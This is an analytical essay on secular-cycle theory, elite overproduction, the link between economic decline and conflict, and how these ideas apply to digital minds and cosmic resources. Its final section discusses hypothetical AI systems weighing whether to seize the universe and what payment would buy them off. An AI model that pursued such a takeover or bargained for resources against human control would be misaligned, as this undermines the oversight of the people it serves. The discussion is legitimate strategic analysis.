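A fixed territory becomes harder to share as more people claim a share. Malthus and Ricardo expected a growing population to level off once wages barely supported a family. In *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), the sociologist Jack Goldstone argued that population growth had instead helped to cause revolutions and rebellions from England and France to Ottoman Turkey, China and Japan. In *Secular Cycles* (2009), Peter Turchin and Sergey Nefedov developed this argument into a theory of why agrarian societies repeatedly rise and break down. A secular cycle is one rise and fall of population, elites and state power, lasting two or three centuries.

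### How a secular cycle works

The cycle begins with few people and plenty of land. Wages are high and rents are low, so families can afford many children. After about a century, most of the good land is being farmed. More people now compete for the same farms and jobs, so wages fall and, as Ricardo's theory predicts, rents rise.

Landowners prosper while their tenants grow poorer. More of the landowners' children survive, and successful commoners join their class, so the elite keeps growing after the rest of the population has stopped. Eventually its members cannot all live as their parents did, however much they take from their tenants. Many turn to the state for salaries and pensions, which raises its costs just as poor taxpayers can pay less. Those who get neither form rival factions, and some lead the discontented poor against the government. Once the state can no longer pay its debts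 or rely on its nobles, order breaks down.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains why the population collapses instead of leveling off. People at the edge of subsistence have no reserves for a bad harvest, are too sickly to survive a plague, and will join any army that feeds them. A disaster can therefore kill a third or more of the population. The survivors have plenty of land, but fighting may continue for generations because the elite shrinks more slowly than the peasantry did.

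Turchin and Nefedov divide the cycle into four phases. The table gives their dates for medieval England.

| Phase | Dates | Population | Real wages | Elite numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 1150–1260 | Grows quickly | Begin to fall | Grow |
| Stagflation | 1260–1315 | Grows slowly, then stops | Fall to their lowest point | Grow |
| Crisis | 1315–1400 | Falls by more than half | Rise | Grow until about 1350, then fall |
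| Depression | 1400–1485 | Stays low | Rise, then stay high | Fall |

They blame the fighting mostly on elite overproduction, which occurs when the number of people seeking elite positions outgrows the number of positions. Even slow growth is enough to cause it. If 1,000 families own 1,000 estates and the number of families grows by 1 percent a year, there are about 2,700 families after a century (1,000 × 1.01¹⁰⁰). If the estates stay whole and nobody can create new ones, about 1,700 families have none, although they descend from owners and may expect to live like them. If the families divide the land equally instead, each has about 37 percent of what its ancestors had.

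### England before and after the Black Death

The landed elite of medieval England grew at almost exactly this rate. *Medieval England*, a draft chapter of Turchin and Nefedov's book, estimates from inheritance records that births and deaths alone would have made the elite 2.67 times as large over the century after 1250.

By 1300, a typical peasant family with 15 acres was barely surviving. After setting aside seed, it had about 7.5 quarters of grain from its harvest. Rent, church tithes, taxes and other dues took 4.3 quarters, leaving 3.2, but the family needed about 4 to eat. The landlord received 19 times as much from the family as the state did. Rents in Cambridgeshire had risen from 2 to 4 pence an acre in 1251 to 12 pence in 1300, and the average income of the great lords had more than doubled in real terms over the century.

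Harvests failed in 1315 and 1316, and the Black Death arrived in 1348. Its first outbreak killed more than 40 percent of peasants, but only 27 percent of major landholders and 8 percent of peers.

| Year | Population | Magnate families | Knights and esquires | People per knight or esquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | about 4 million | 160 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 1300 | 6 million | 200 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
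| 1400 | 2.5 million | 100 | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| 1500 | 2.3 million | 60 | 1,300 | 1,800 |

The figures for 1200 are little better than guesses, but the pattern after 1300 is clearer. The plague left each knight or esquire with half as many people to support him, and those people could demand better terms. Output fell by less than population, so the survivors had more land or higher wages (Broadberry 2024). Rural wages more than tripled between the 1310s and the 1430s. Landlords passed laws to hold wages down, but each could attract workers by paying slightly more than his neighbors, so the limits soon failed.

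For a time, nobles made up their losses by fighting in France, where they collected wages, plunder and ransoms. After the French drove them out of almost everywhere but Calais around 1450, they turned on each other. Royal pensions were already taking nearly a third of the crown's revenue, and its debt had grown from £168,000 in 1433 to £372,000 in 1450. The average lord's band of followers had grown from 50 to more than 150 people since the early fourteenth century. Private feuds merged into the Wars of the Roses, which lasted from 1455 to 1485.

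The list of revolts in *Medieval England* includes about 8 years of rebellion or civil war in the thirteenth century, 13 in the fourteenth and 33 in the fifteenth. Yet ordinary people ate best in the fifteenth century, the most violent of the three. Meat rose from 4 percent of the value of Norfolk harvest workers' food in 1256 to close to 30 percent by the early 1400s. A shortage of land among the poor therefore cannot be the main reason for the Wars of the Roses. Too many nobles living off too few tenants is a better explanation, though the loss of France and Henry VI's bouts of insanity also contributed.

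By 1485, the elite had shrunk to about a third of its size in the early fourteenth century, and the fighting soon died down. Executions and battles contributed to the elite's decline, as did families' failure to produce male heirs. The biggest change at the top was that fewer people could join. The crown summoned 60 new families to Parliament as nobles between 1300 and 1325, but only 11 between 1400 and 1425. A society can therefore, in principle, reduce the number of claimants to elite positions without killing any of them.

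### The stress formula

Goldstone combined the pressures on the population, the elite and the state into a single political stress indicator. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, modified it to

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP, or mass mobilization potential, measures how ready ordinary people are to revolt. It is

MMP = (1/w) × (U/N) × A

where w is the relative wage, meaning a worker's wage divided by economic output per person. U/N is the share of the population living in cities, where people can organize more easily. A is the share aged 20 to 29, when people are most open to radical ideas.

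EMP, or elite mobilization potential, measures competition within the elite:

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN)

Here ε is average elite income divided by output per person, E is the number of elites, N is the total population, and s is the number of government posts per person. E/(sN) is therefore the number of elites per government post.

SFD is state fiscal distress. In the later version by Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, it is

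SFD = (Y/G) × (1 − T)

where Y/G is government debt divided by annual output, and T is the share of people who trust the government.

Because the three terms multiply, doubling all of them raises stress eightfold. The formula also assigns zero stress to a government without debt, however angry its people are, which cannot be right. It is better suited to tracking one country over time than to judging how close a country is to revolt.

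Elite numbers matter more than the formula suggests at first sight. Turchin assumes that elites share whatever output is left after paying workers. If e is the elite's share of the population and λ is the share that works, then ε = (1 − λw)/e. Substituting this into EMP gives

EMP = e²/(s(1 − λw))

Doubling the elite quadruples EMP, because twice as many people compete for each post and each has half the income. If the elite grew to 2.7 times its size while the number of posts, the population and wages stayed constant, EMP would rise more than sevenfold.

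Falling wages initially reduce elite mobilization potential (EMP), since they leave the elite more to share. But in Turchin's model they also make it easier for employers to get rich and join the elite, so competition among the elite eventually becomes worse than before. He estimates that elite numbers began to rise about 20 years after relative wages began to fall, in both nineteenth- and twentieth-century America. Elite competition may therefore start to build while the rich are doing well and politics is calm.

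### America and the forecast for 2020

Turchin argues that in nineteenth-century America, farmland in the Northeast was filling up by about 1820, so farmers' children moved to the cities and competed for work. Relative wages fell, the number of manufacturers grew, and the stress he calculated rose sharply in the 1850s, just before the Civil War. The western frontier was still open, but by his account immigration from Europe roughly offset migration to the West.

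He thinks that something similar began in the late 1960s, when the baby-boom generation, more women and more immigrants entered the workforce. Labor supply overtook demand, while employers and politicians became less willing to support high wages. Using a model, he estimates that the elite share of the population tripled after 1980.

The direct evidence for this increase is mixed. The share of households worth at least $10 million in 1995 dollars rose from 0.08 percent in 1983 to 0.40 percent in 2007. However, economic growth pushes more people past any fixed threshold, and a new millionaire does not necessarily want political power. Turchin also notes that the number of candidates for the House of Representatives, which has a fixed number of seats, rose by 54 percent between 2000 and 2010. But it had risen only 12 percent by 2008, and it fell again in 2012.

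In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin forecast that the next decade would probably bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev later checked the forecast against counts of demonstrations and riots up to 2018. Both had declined for decades before 2010 and then became about ten times as frequent in the United States and Britain. They finished the analysis by January 2020, before the pandemic, the mass protests over the killing of George Floyd, and the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 by a crowd trying to keep Donald Trump in office.

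Turchin was right about the direction when many commentators expected the opposite. But unrest was so low in 2010 that it had much more room to rise than to fall. Most American events after 2010 were also peaceful, with demonstrations outnumbering riots five to one, whereas riots had been more common in the 1960s. Unrest rose in France, Italy and Spain as well, although nobody had calculated the stress indicator for them. The financial crisis of 2008 and the spending cuts that followed could explain much of the rise in all five countries.

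It is also unclear how much of the forecast came from the formula. Turchin and Korotayev describe it as the basis, but Turchin did not publish the details of the American model until 2013. The letter, as quoted in Mauldin Economics' *This Was All Predicted 10 Years Ago*, also pointed to a supposed economic wave lasting 40 to 60 years and to spikes of unrest around 1870, 1920 and 1970, a 50-year pattern that gives the same date, 2020, without the formula.

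On his blog, Turchin has since made a more demanding forecast, that violence in the 2020s will be worse than around 1970 and perhaps as bad as around 1920. This is a better test because he tied it to a measure of violence he had published in 2012. The decade has three years left.

### Whether the theory could fail a test

Nearly all the cases that Turchin and Korotayev list in support of the theory are crises. The list can show that stress often comes before a breakdown, but not how often stress builds up without one. In an interview with the Japan Economic Foundation, Turchin says that he and his colleagues have studied nearly 200 past societies, but he describes these too as societies that slid into crisis. A fair test would also include societies with large elites and heavy debts that stayed peaceful. Britain in the 1830s and 1840s is an exception on the list, since the Chartist movement's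 mass protests for the vote did not lead to a revolution.

Turchin and Korotayev concede that the first tests were partly circular, because Goldstone used some of the same data to build the theory, but they reply that later researchers tested the theory on new cases. One such case is Qing China, where the population grew fourfold while the number of elite positions stagnated. Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues argue in *Structural-Demographic Analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) Collapse in China* that the resulting competition combined with popular discontent and the state's money problems to cause major rebellions.

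A new case is weaker evidence for a theory if researchers can adjust the measures to fit it. Turchin held the fiscal term constant for the 1850s because the American government had no fiscal crisis then. To explain modern wages, he used the minimum wage to represent social attitudes toward workers and chose a five-year delay that made the model's turning point match the data. A commenter on Turchin's newsletter complains that if wages improve, a defender of the theory can point to elites, debt or political division instead. Turchin and Korotayev reasonably answer that countries have different institutions and so need different versions of the model, but each adjustment makes a good fit less informative.

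The Civil War also shows how a good fit can mislead. Turchin's model covers four northeastern states and leaves out slavery, which most historians consider the main cause of the war. Competition among northern elites may have made compromise harder, but it doesn't explain what the two sides were fighting about. Historians also disagree about what caused the rebellions of the seventeenth century. Goldstone notes in *East and West in the Seventeenth Century* that some attribute them to changes in capitalism or absolute monarchy, and others to shifts in trade and power between countries.

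The medieval evidence depends partly on a disputed population figure. *English Medieval Population* reviews the case for a peak of about 4 million rather than 6 million. Turchin and Nefedov say this hardly matters, because their argument relies on relative changes. But with the lower figure, there would have been about 1,300 people per knight or esquire in the year 1300, so the drop to 1,000 by 1400 would have been much smaller. They also admit that the plague came from outside the system, and that without it the population would have fallen more slowly and by less.

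It is also uncertain whether the cycles are real. *Application of Mathematical Models to English Secular Cycles* moves the start of the medieval cycle from 1150 to 1070 and the end of the next one from 1730 to 1690. If the dates can move this much, many histories could be made to look cyclical. *The Kondratiev cycle and the population* adds that averaging data on unrest over long periods can create waves absent from the original data. Turchin and Korotayev reply that they expect pressure to build up and release repeatedly, but not in cycles of a fixed length.

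Even the theory's supporters acknowledge that it can't yet predict much. In *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown*, Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone list three unsolved problems: how to tell when a stable country has become fragile, whether protests will grow into a revolution, and who will join radical movements. The evidence makes it plausible that surplus elites and weak state finances contribute to breakdowns, but it is not strong enough to establish a regular cycle or predict when the next crisis will come.

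### Whether fixed land or growing numbers drive the cycle

Land does not appear in the stress formula. It matters only through its effect on wages, elite incomes and the state's finances, and other things can affect these too. Suppose that the number of claimants grows at a rate n and the number of positions at a rate p. The number of claimants per position then grows at about

n − p

Fixed land keeps p close to zero, but this causes no crowding if n is also zero. The number of claimants can also grow faster than an expanding economy, as Turchin thinks happened in America. England had plenty of land after the plague, but its nobles had too few tenants to support them.

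An interstellar civilization could therefore have this problem long before saturation. If its territory grows by a fraction 3/t a year, where t is the number of years since expansion began, a population growing by 1 percent a year will grow faster than the territory from about year 300. A population that stopped growing, however, could live at saturation indefinitely without becoming more crowded.

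### Minds that copy themselves

Human populations take decades to double, but people can copy software as fast as they can supply computers to run it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider AI systems that have interests of their own and might deserve a share of resources. They argue that copying could let the population of these systems grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as the human population does in centuries. If people keep making copies as long as each earns at least what it costs to run, wages could fall to that cost, which may be far too low to support a human.

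The usual proposal for people who lose their jobs to AI is a basic income for everyone. Suppose a government has enough money to support ten billion people, and a million digital minds with an equal right to payments double in number every month. They outnumber the humans after 14 months. Within two years, each payment is less than a thousandth of its original size. If the government instead spends the money wherever it supports the most life, nearly all of it goes to digital minds, because they are cheaper to support.

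Copying could also cause elite overproduction directly. In England, the children of nobles took decades to grow up and compete for positions. A thousand copies of an AI system that runs a government department would all have the skills for the job immediately, and perhaps the same ambition, but the department would still need only one head. The copies would not necessarily cause trouble, since designers could create minds that wanted very little. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. But minds that wanted resources to make more copies of themselves could soon outnumber minds that wanted little, unless something stopped them.

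No population of digital minds could keep doubling for long, because it would run out of computers. If ten billion minds doubled every year, there would be one for each of the endowment's 10²¹ stars after 37 years, but nothing from Earth could have traveled more than 37 light-years by then. A growing population would therefore press on the resources near home almost immediately. It is also uncertain whether such minds will exist in large numbers. *Digital Minds* points out that the kinds of AI system that could be conscious may turn out to have little commercial value, though it also warns of a rapid population explosion if they do prove valuable and nothing counteracts their growth.

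Shulman and Bostrom argue that societies would restrict human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Similar rules for digital minds could protect the basic income by requiring anyone who makes a copy to set aside enough money to support it. A quota could limit the number of minds. The creator of a copy might also have to share a single vote with it, so that nobody could win an election by making voters. An agreement on shares of the endowment would also have to stop parties from copying themselves to claim more.

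A quota that kept n at zero would remove the population growth that drives the cycle. It would have to be very strict over cosmic times, because even a population growing 0.001 percent a year becomes 2.7 times as large in 100,000 years. A quota would not entirely stop elite overproduction, because more members of a constant population could start to seek the highest positions. But it would cap the number of rivals at the number of minds allowed, whereas unlimited copying could keep adding rivals as long as there were computers to run them.

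## Whether shrinking economies are more dangerous than stagnant ones

Once a civilization at saturation was living off stored energy, its total resources would shrink, and each member's share would fall even if a strict quota stopped population growth. It therefore matters whether falling incomes are more dangerous than flat ones. Most of the statistical evidence comes from research on civil conflict in poor countries.

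### Being poor, standing still and getting poorer

Low income, zero growth and falling income are different conditions, though people who write about stagnation often treat them as one. Both poor and rich countries can grow or shrink. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, call the link between low income per person and civil war the most robust finding of earlier research. That finding compares poor countries with rich ones, so it is weak evidence about what happens when either kind stops growing.

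Researchers have proposed several ways a change in income could lead to war. When wages fall, fighters give up less income by fighting, which economists call a lower opportunity cost, and armed groups find it easier to recruit. Whoever controls the state collects its revenue, so a drop in revenue makes the state less worth seizing. But a poorer government also has less state capacity, meaning the ability to control its territory and to defeat rebels or buy them off. Finally, people may rebel because they are doing worse than they expected.

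| Channel | If incomes fall | If incomes stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | More conflict | No change |
| State as a prize | Less conflict | No change |
| State capacity | More conflict | No change |
| Disappointed expectations | More conflict | More conflict, if people had expected to get richer |

"No change" here means no change from the year before. A growing economy would have steadily raised both what people could lose and what they could win by fighting.

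### Rainfall and conflict in Africa

A simple comparison of growth and war cannot show which causes the other. Fighting destroys wealth. Di Maio and Sunde (2025) point out in *Conflict and investment* that people who expect a war may also stop investing, and the resulting poverty may help to bring the war about.

Miguel and his coauthors used rainfall to isolate income changes that war could not have caused. In the median African country, farmers irrigate only 1 percent of the cropland, so a dry year means a poor harvest. Their data covered 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. When rainfall rose by 10 percent from one year to the next, economic growth was about half a percentage point higher that year and 0.3 points higher the year after. They estimated how conflict responded to the part of growth that rainfall could explain.

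A year counted as a conflict year if fighting between a government and an armed group killed at least 25 people, and 27 percent of country-years in the sample met that threshold. A fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points, nearly half the average risk. Output per person in the average economy was already shrinking by about half a percent a year, so such a fall usually meant lower incomes rather than just slower growth.

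This effect is large but uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 24 points. Rainfall also predicts growth only weakly in these data, which makes the method less reliable. Without this method, there is almost no relationship in the data between growth and conflict a year later. Miguel and colleagues suggest that errors in African income statistics hide the relationship, but they admit that their results cast some doubt on this explanation.

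The paper only briefly mentions its most useful result for comparing decline with stagnation. Bad shocks did not have a significantly different effect from good ones, and the relationship between rainfall and conflict was close to a straight line. If that is right, zero growth is not a threshold, and going from 5 percent growth to none would be about as dangerous as going from none to a 5 percent decline.

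Ciccone, in a 2011 comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected to the use of yearly changes in rainfall. Rainfall tends to return to its average, so a normal year after a very wet one looks like a drought if you look only at the change. *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict* goes further, arguing that methods not designed for temporary shocks can suggest that a fall in income raises the risk of conflict when it actually lowers it. Satyanath and Miguel (2011), in *Re-examining Economics Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their findings also hold with rainfall levels, but conceded that the link between rainfall and growth weakened after 2000. Rain may also affect fighting in ways unrelated to income, so the original study is better evidence that bad years can raise the risk of conflict than of how much they raise it.

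### Farm goods and oil

World prices offer another test, because a small exporter can do little to change them. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that changes in export prices had no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts, even when the changes were large and the countries were at high risk. Rising prices seemed to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. This counts against the idea that people fight over the state as a prize, since richer states should then attract more fighting. The difference between new and existing wars may also be one reason these results disagree with the rainfall study, which counted every year of conflict and so mixed the two.

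Another possible reason is that prices of different goods have opposite effects. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, searched more than 3,300 records and found 46 studies that used price changes as natural experiments. They could put the results of 37 on a common scale. The table shows the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when a price rises by one standard deviation. The last column allows the true effect to vary from study to study.

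| Commodity | Estimates | Average effect | Average if true effects vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Commercially mined minerals | 4 | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| Several types together | 10 | +0.004 | +0.006 |
| All types, weighted equally | 88 | −0.001 | +0.004 |

These numbers are small, but prices can swing widely. The farm estimate implies that attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia fell by 55 percent when coffee prices rose by 190 percent between 1993 and 1998. However, the farm result is less certain than it looks, because the smaller figure in the last column could easily be due to chance.

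Blair and colleagues explain the difference between coffee and oil by how much labor each needs. Higher coffee prices create work, which keeps people out of armed groups. An oil field employs few people, so a higher oil price mainly increases what there is to steal. Mining diamonds and gold by hand also creates work, but both are so easy to steal that higher prices still lead to slightly more conflict. Higher crop prices can also make conflict worse. One study found that higher banana prices did so, but only where large plantations grew the fruit.

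Decline in an automated economy might affect conflict more as it would in an oil field than on a coffee farm. If Trammell and Patel are right that the owners of natural resources will eventually receive nearly all income, a fall in the value of those resources would leave less to fight over without costing many people their jobs. Decline could then reduce conflict, at least through these two channels.

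The same price change can also make some people richer and others poorer. In *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, McGuirk and Burke (2017) divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometers wide and compared areas that grow food with areas that have to buy it. In food-growing areas, a typical rise in crop prices reduced battles over territory by about 15 percent. But it increased riots and attacks on civilians there by 17 percent, because wages bought less food and there was more worth stealing. The food price spike of 2004 to 2008 made battles 13 percent less likely through its effect on producers and 19 percent more likely through its effect on consumers.

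McGuirk and Burke found these opposite effects under the same government, with fewer battles where people sold food and more where they bought it. This helps to separate opportunity cost from state capacity, because higher export revenue should have reduced fighting across the whole country if it worked by strengthening the government. The result for buyers is weaker evidence, since it usually loses statistical significance once they allow for events that affected the whole continent in a given year.

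### Whether falls do what rises undo

Laville and Mandon (2025), in *Internal conflicts and shocks*, found that rises in farm income reduced the local risk of conflict, but falls in farm income had no effect on average. Booms in oil or minerals also had no effect on average. They used 2,464 estimates from 64 studies of local conflict, sorted by whether income rose or fell and whether the cause lay in farming or in mining and drilling. The findings are corrected for publication bias, which arises when journals prefer some results to others.

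Taken at face value, this means that growth helps to keep the peace, and that decline is no more dangerous than stagnation. A civilization's risk of conflict would rise when growth stopped, but would not rise further when its income began to fall. Mandon argues in the World Bank's *Do local economic conditions influence the risk of internal conflicts?* that this asymmetry is a sign that grievances and state capacity matter as well as income.

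The asymmetry may partly reflect how researchers study the two cases. The falls in farm income they study mostly come from droughts, floods and poor rains, whereas many of the rises come from higher prices or demand, so the comparison is partly between weather and markets. Many price studies also fit a single straight line through rises and falls. If such a study finds that a 10 percent rise in price reduces conflict, it implies that a 10 percent fall increases conflict by the same amount, however the researchers describe the result.

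Researchers also disagree about publication bias. Blair and colleagues looked for it in the price studies and found none, but Laville and Mandon found that studies were less likely to be published if they did not confirm their authors' expectations. In a blog post in *Societes, Governance and Conflict*, they add that nearly 70 percent of studies examine the harmful effects of income shocks, and that journals favor those in which conflict rises after income falls. This bias would make decline look more dangerous in the published work than it is.

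Lost income can also have large effects on particular groups even when its average effect is zero. In *A Conditional Model of Local Income Shock and Civil Conflict*, Buhaug, Croicu and colleagues (2021) studied ethnic groups around the world from 1971 to 2013. They used drought on each group's own farmland during the growing season as a sign of lost income. Such a loss made little difference by itself to whether a group rebelled, but it mattered for groups that had recently lost political power, especially if they were poor and depended on farming. Losing power had a much weaker effect when incomes did not fall.

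This is some of the best evidence that disappointed expectations lead to conflict, though resentment at losing power would produce the same pattern. It also fits with Turchin's emphasis on people who have lost, or failed to reach, a position they thought was theirs. How a society divides its losses may therefore matter more than their size.

### How researchers build a price index

*Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, November 2025) reanalyzes the data that Bazzi and Blattman used, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. Ciccone, who had earlier challenged the rainfall study, argues that Bazzi and Blattman's method of averaging prices hides a real effect.

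A country that exports several goods needs a single index of their prices, in which each good counts according to its share of exports. Bazzi and Blattman updated the shares every year, using averages from a few years earlier. Suppose that coffee costs twice as much as it did in the base year, cotton costs the same as it did then, and coffee's share of exports drops from 60 percent to 40. The index is

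P = (coffee price)^s × (cotton price)^(1 − s)

where s is coffee's share. With both prices at 100 in the base year, P drops from 152 to 132, a fall of 13 percent, although neither price has moved. If farmers abandoned their coffee because they saw a war coming, the index would record a price shock that the approaching war had caused. Using earlier shares does not fully solve this problem, because political trouble often disrupts an economy years before the fighting starts.

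Ciccone therefore kept each country's shares fixed. A typical three-year rise in farm prices then reduced the risk of a new civil war by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, about 30 percent of the usual risk. In sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, the reduction was about 60 percent. With changing shares, the estimated effects were less than half as large and could be due to chance. An index based only on each country's main farm export gave results in between, which were not statistically significant for the full period.

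The argument for fixed shares is convincing, but the new result does not completely overturn the old one. Both methods find fewer wars when farm prices rise, and their margins of error overlap. Civil wars are rare in these data because the definition requires at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. The African result since 1980 rests on roughly 26 outbreaks, so a few more or fewer could change it. Ciccone's estimates also assume that rises and falls have equal and opposite effects, so they cannot settle whether Laville and Mandon's asymmetry is real.

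### Countries that stopped shrinking

Studies of price shocks follow countries for a few years at a time. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, instead ask how countries became rich over decades and centuries. They split the average growth of income per person, g, into

g = (1 − f) × g₊ + f × g₋

where f is the share of years in which the economy shrank, g₊ is its average growth in the other years, and g₋ is its average (negative) growth when it shrank. The table compares countries with incomes above $20,000 and below $2,000 per person in 2000. The growth rates in the second and third rows follow from their figures.

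| 1950–2011 | Richest countries | Poorest countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years shrinking | 16% | 37% |
| Growth in growing years | about 3.8% | about 3.9% |
| Growth in shrinking years | −2.3% | about −4.4% |
| Average growth over all years | 2.8% | 0.85% |

In years when their economies grew, the poorest countries grew as fast as the richest. They fell behind mainly because their economies shrank more often and more sharply. Differences in shrinking account for 64 percent of the gap in average growth. The history of today's rich countries is similar. In 18 countries of Europe and the New World, average growth rose from 1.4 percent a year between 1820 and 1870 to 2.55 percent between 1950 and 2008, and less shrinking explains 79 percent of the improvement.

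Their data also show that stagnant economies in the past were rarely steady. In Britain between 1700 and 1750, income per person grew by an average of only 0.15 percent a year. But it rose by 2.85 percent in a typical good year and fell by 2.78 percent in a typical bad one, and 48 percent of years were bad. People who cite preindustrial history to show that stagnation causes strife are therefore citing economies that also shrank repeatedly, whereas an economy that stayed flat year after year would be new.

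Countries whose economies seldom shrink are also politically stable. The economic historians Broadberry and Wallis counted how often governments since 1875 had ended outside the normal rules, for example through a coup or a civil war. The share was 4 percent in the 18 countries and 25 percent elsewhere. But they think that stable institutions prevent shrinking, so their figures cannot show that shrinking causes unrest. Among countries in the middle of the income range, political upheaval became rarer as income rose, even though the economies shrank about equally often.

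The interwar years are the nearest case of severe decline in rich countries. Five of the 18 rich countries lost their democracies in the 1920s and 1930s. The Depression helped destroy German democracy, but Italian democracy had fallen years before the Depression began, and American democracy survived it. Decline in a rich country can be dangerous, but these cases are too few and too different to show how often it is.

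### Stagnant villages in Sicily

Nineteenth-century Sicily allows a rare comparison of places that grew and places that did not. In 1810 the kingdom introduced a 5 percent tax on urban property rents only in municipalities with more than 2,000 inhabitants. In *Threat of taxation, stagnation and social unrest*, Lax-Martinez, Rohner and Saia (2022) compared municipalities just above this threshold with those just below it, because the two groups should otherwise have been very similar.

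Untaxed villages were about four times as likely as taxed ones to have taken part in the revolt of 1860, when Giuseppe Garibaldi's volunteers overthrew the Bourbon king. A village counts as having taken part if anyone from it later received a medal for fighting on the rebel side. Lax-Martinez and colleagues argue that the untaxed villages had avoided growing to avoid being taxed. Between 1806 and 1833, the population of taxed villages grew by about 29 percentage points more than that of untaxed ones, and by 1861 the gap had widened to about 50 points. The researchers found no clear sign that the tax had paid for better government, which makes state capacity a less likely explanation.

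Of these studies, this one comes closest to separating stagnation from decline, and it suggests that stagnation alone can cause unrest. But the estimated gap in the chance of unrest, 53 percentage points, has a wide margin of error, and the true figure could be as low as 7. The study also has no data on village incomes and uses population growth instead. A village that kept newcomers out might have had more land per person, so its people might not have been poorer. The exemption depended on the 1806 census, so staying small made sense only if villagers expected officials to count them again.

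Even if the explanation is right, the untaxed villages were stagnating while their neighbors grew. The difference was greatest where a taxed village was close by, probably because people could easily move there. Those who stayed could see others getting ahead, and the most contented may have been among those who left. At saturation nobody would be growing, so people would have less reason to resent falling behind.

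### Sudden shocks and slow decline

In a poor farming country, decline is probably more dangerous than stagnation. Evidence from African rainfall and farm prices supports this, and Laville and Mandon's finding is the main reason to doubt it. The case is much weaker for a country that depends on oil income, where falling oil prices seem to reduce conflict. There is not enough evidence to say whether stagnation is safer than decline in general.

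Almost all of these studies also concern sudden changes. The typical price shock in Ciccone's global data was about 19 percent over three years, and growth in the African rainfall sample typically differed from its average by about seven percentage points. Berman and Couttenier's *External Shocks, Internal Shots* includes longer-lasting events, such as financial crises in the countries that buy African exports, but even those pass within a few years. Nobody has data on a rich society whose income fell slightly every year for centuries, with everyone knowing in advance that it would.

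Such a decline could have the opposite effect on the incentive to fight. McGuirk and Burke's argument about battles over land depends on the fall in income being temporary. A bad harvest reduces what a farmer gives up by fighting this year, but not what captured land will produce over a lifetime. Suppose that an attacker gives up one year's income from a piece of land in order to win another piece like it, which will yield income from next year on. If income grows at a rate g and the attacker's discount factor is b, the prize is worth

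b(1 + g)/(1 − b(1 + g))

times this year's income. The table uses a discount factor of 0.95.

| Path of income | Value of the prize, as a multiple of income given up |
|---|---|
| Grows 2% a year | 31 |
| Flat | 19 |
| Falls 2% a year, as expected | 13.5 |
| 20% lower this year, then back to normal | 24 |
| 20% lower from now on | 19 |

One bad year makes an attack more tempting. A permanent drop in income has no effect, because the attacker gives up less by fighting but also wins less. An attack is less tempting under a steady decline that everyone expects than under a flat income. In the repeated game, however, shrinking future payoffs made cooperation harder. A shrinking economy is therefore more likely than a stagnant one to see conflict where the promise of future cooperation keeps the peace, and less likely where the main temptation is to seize something and keep it.

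People who have long expected a decline are also less likely to feel cheated by it, and their government has time to adjust. But a loss of half a percent a year halves income in about 140 years, and poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, so a society could gradually become dangerous even if no single year's loss caused trouble. This would take much longer if people started with shares of the cosmic endowment, since someone with 100 billion stars could lose half of them 30 times in a row and still own more than 90 stars.

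## Whether humans and AI systems would want the same resources

Saturation fixes the total resources, but how hard humans and AI systems would bargain over them depends on what each wants them for. Someone with 100 billion stars who wanted only a comfortable life would hardly notice losing half of them, while someone who wanted the stars to support as many happy lives as possible would lose half of what they cared about.

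### When one galaxy is nearly enough

Suppose humans could get 99.9 percent of what they want from the Milky Way alone, while an AI system with linear returns wants all 20 billion galaxies within reach. Humans would lose only 0.1 percent of what they want by giving up the other galaxies, and the AI would lose one 20-billionth of its possible total by leaving them the Milky Way. The AI would do better to leave it alone if taking it would use up or destroy more than one galaxy's worth of resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a similar hypothetical division between people with ordinary moral views, who would get the Milky Way, and people who want the greatest total happiness, who would get everything else. Each group would have a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

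The AI might instead be the party that is easy to satisfy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers AI systems that think they have a 50 percent chance of seizing the universe. One with linear returns would turn down any offer of less than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the people making it. Another might value a wealth of w dollars at

u = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

which means that its first few hundred dollars are worth nearly as much to it as everything else in existence. It would give up the attempt for about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51 percent chance that humans would pay. But no sum would be enough if it were more confident of winning than of receiving the money, so this approach fails with an AI that is almost certain to win.

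An AI that would be content with a millionth of the universe might get it without a bargain. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* suggests that if such AI systems had helped humans prevent a takeover, at least one person in a thousand would probably be willing to reward them with a thousandth of their resources. An AI with logarithmic returns, which values each doubling of its resources equally, would behave much like one content with a millionth. Suppose that the universe could support 10⁵⁴ lives and that a billion AI systems split a millionth of it. Each would have enough for 10³⁹ lives, compared with 10⁴⁴ if they split a tenth. Going from almost nothing to the smaller share covers 39 powers of ten, and the larger share adds only five more, so the smaller share provides most of the value.

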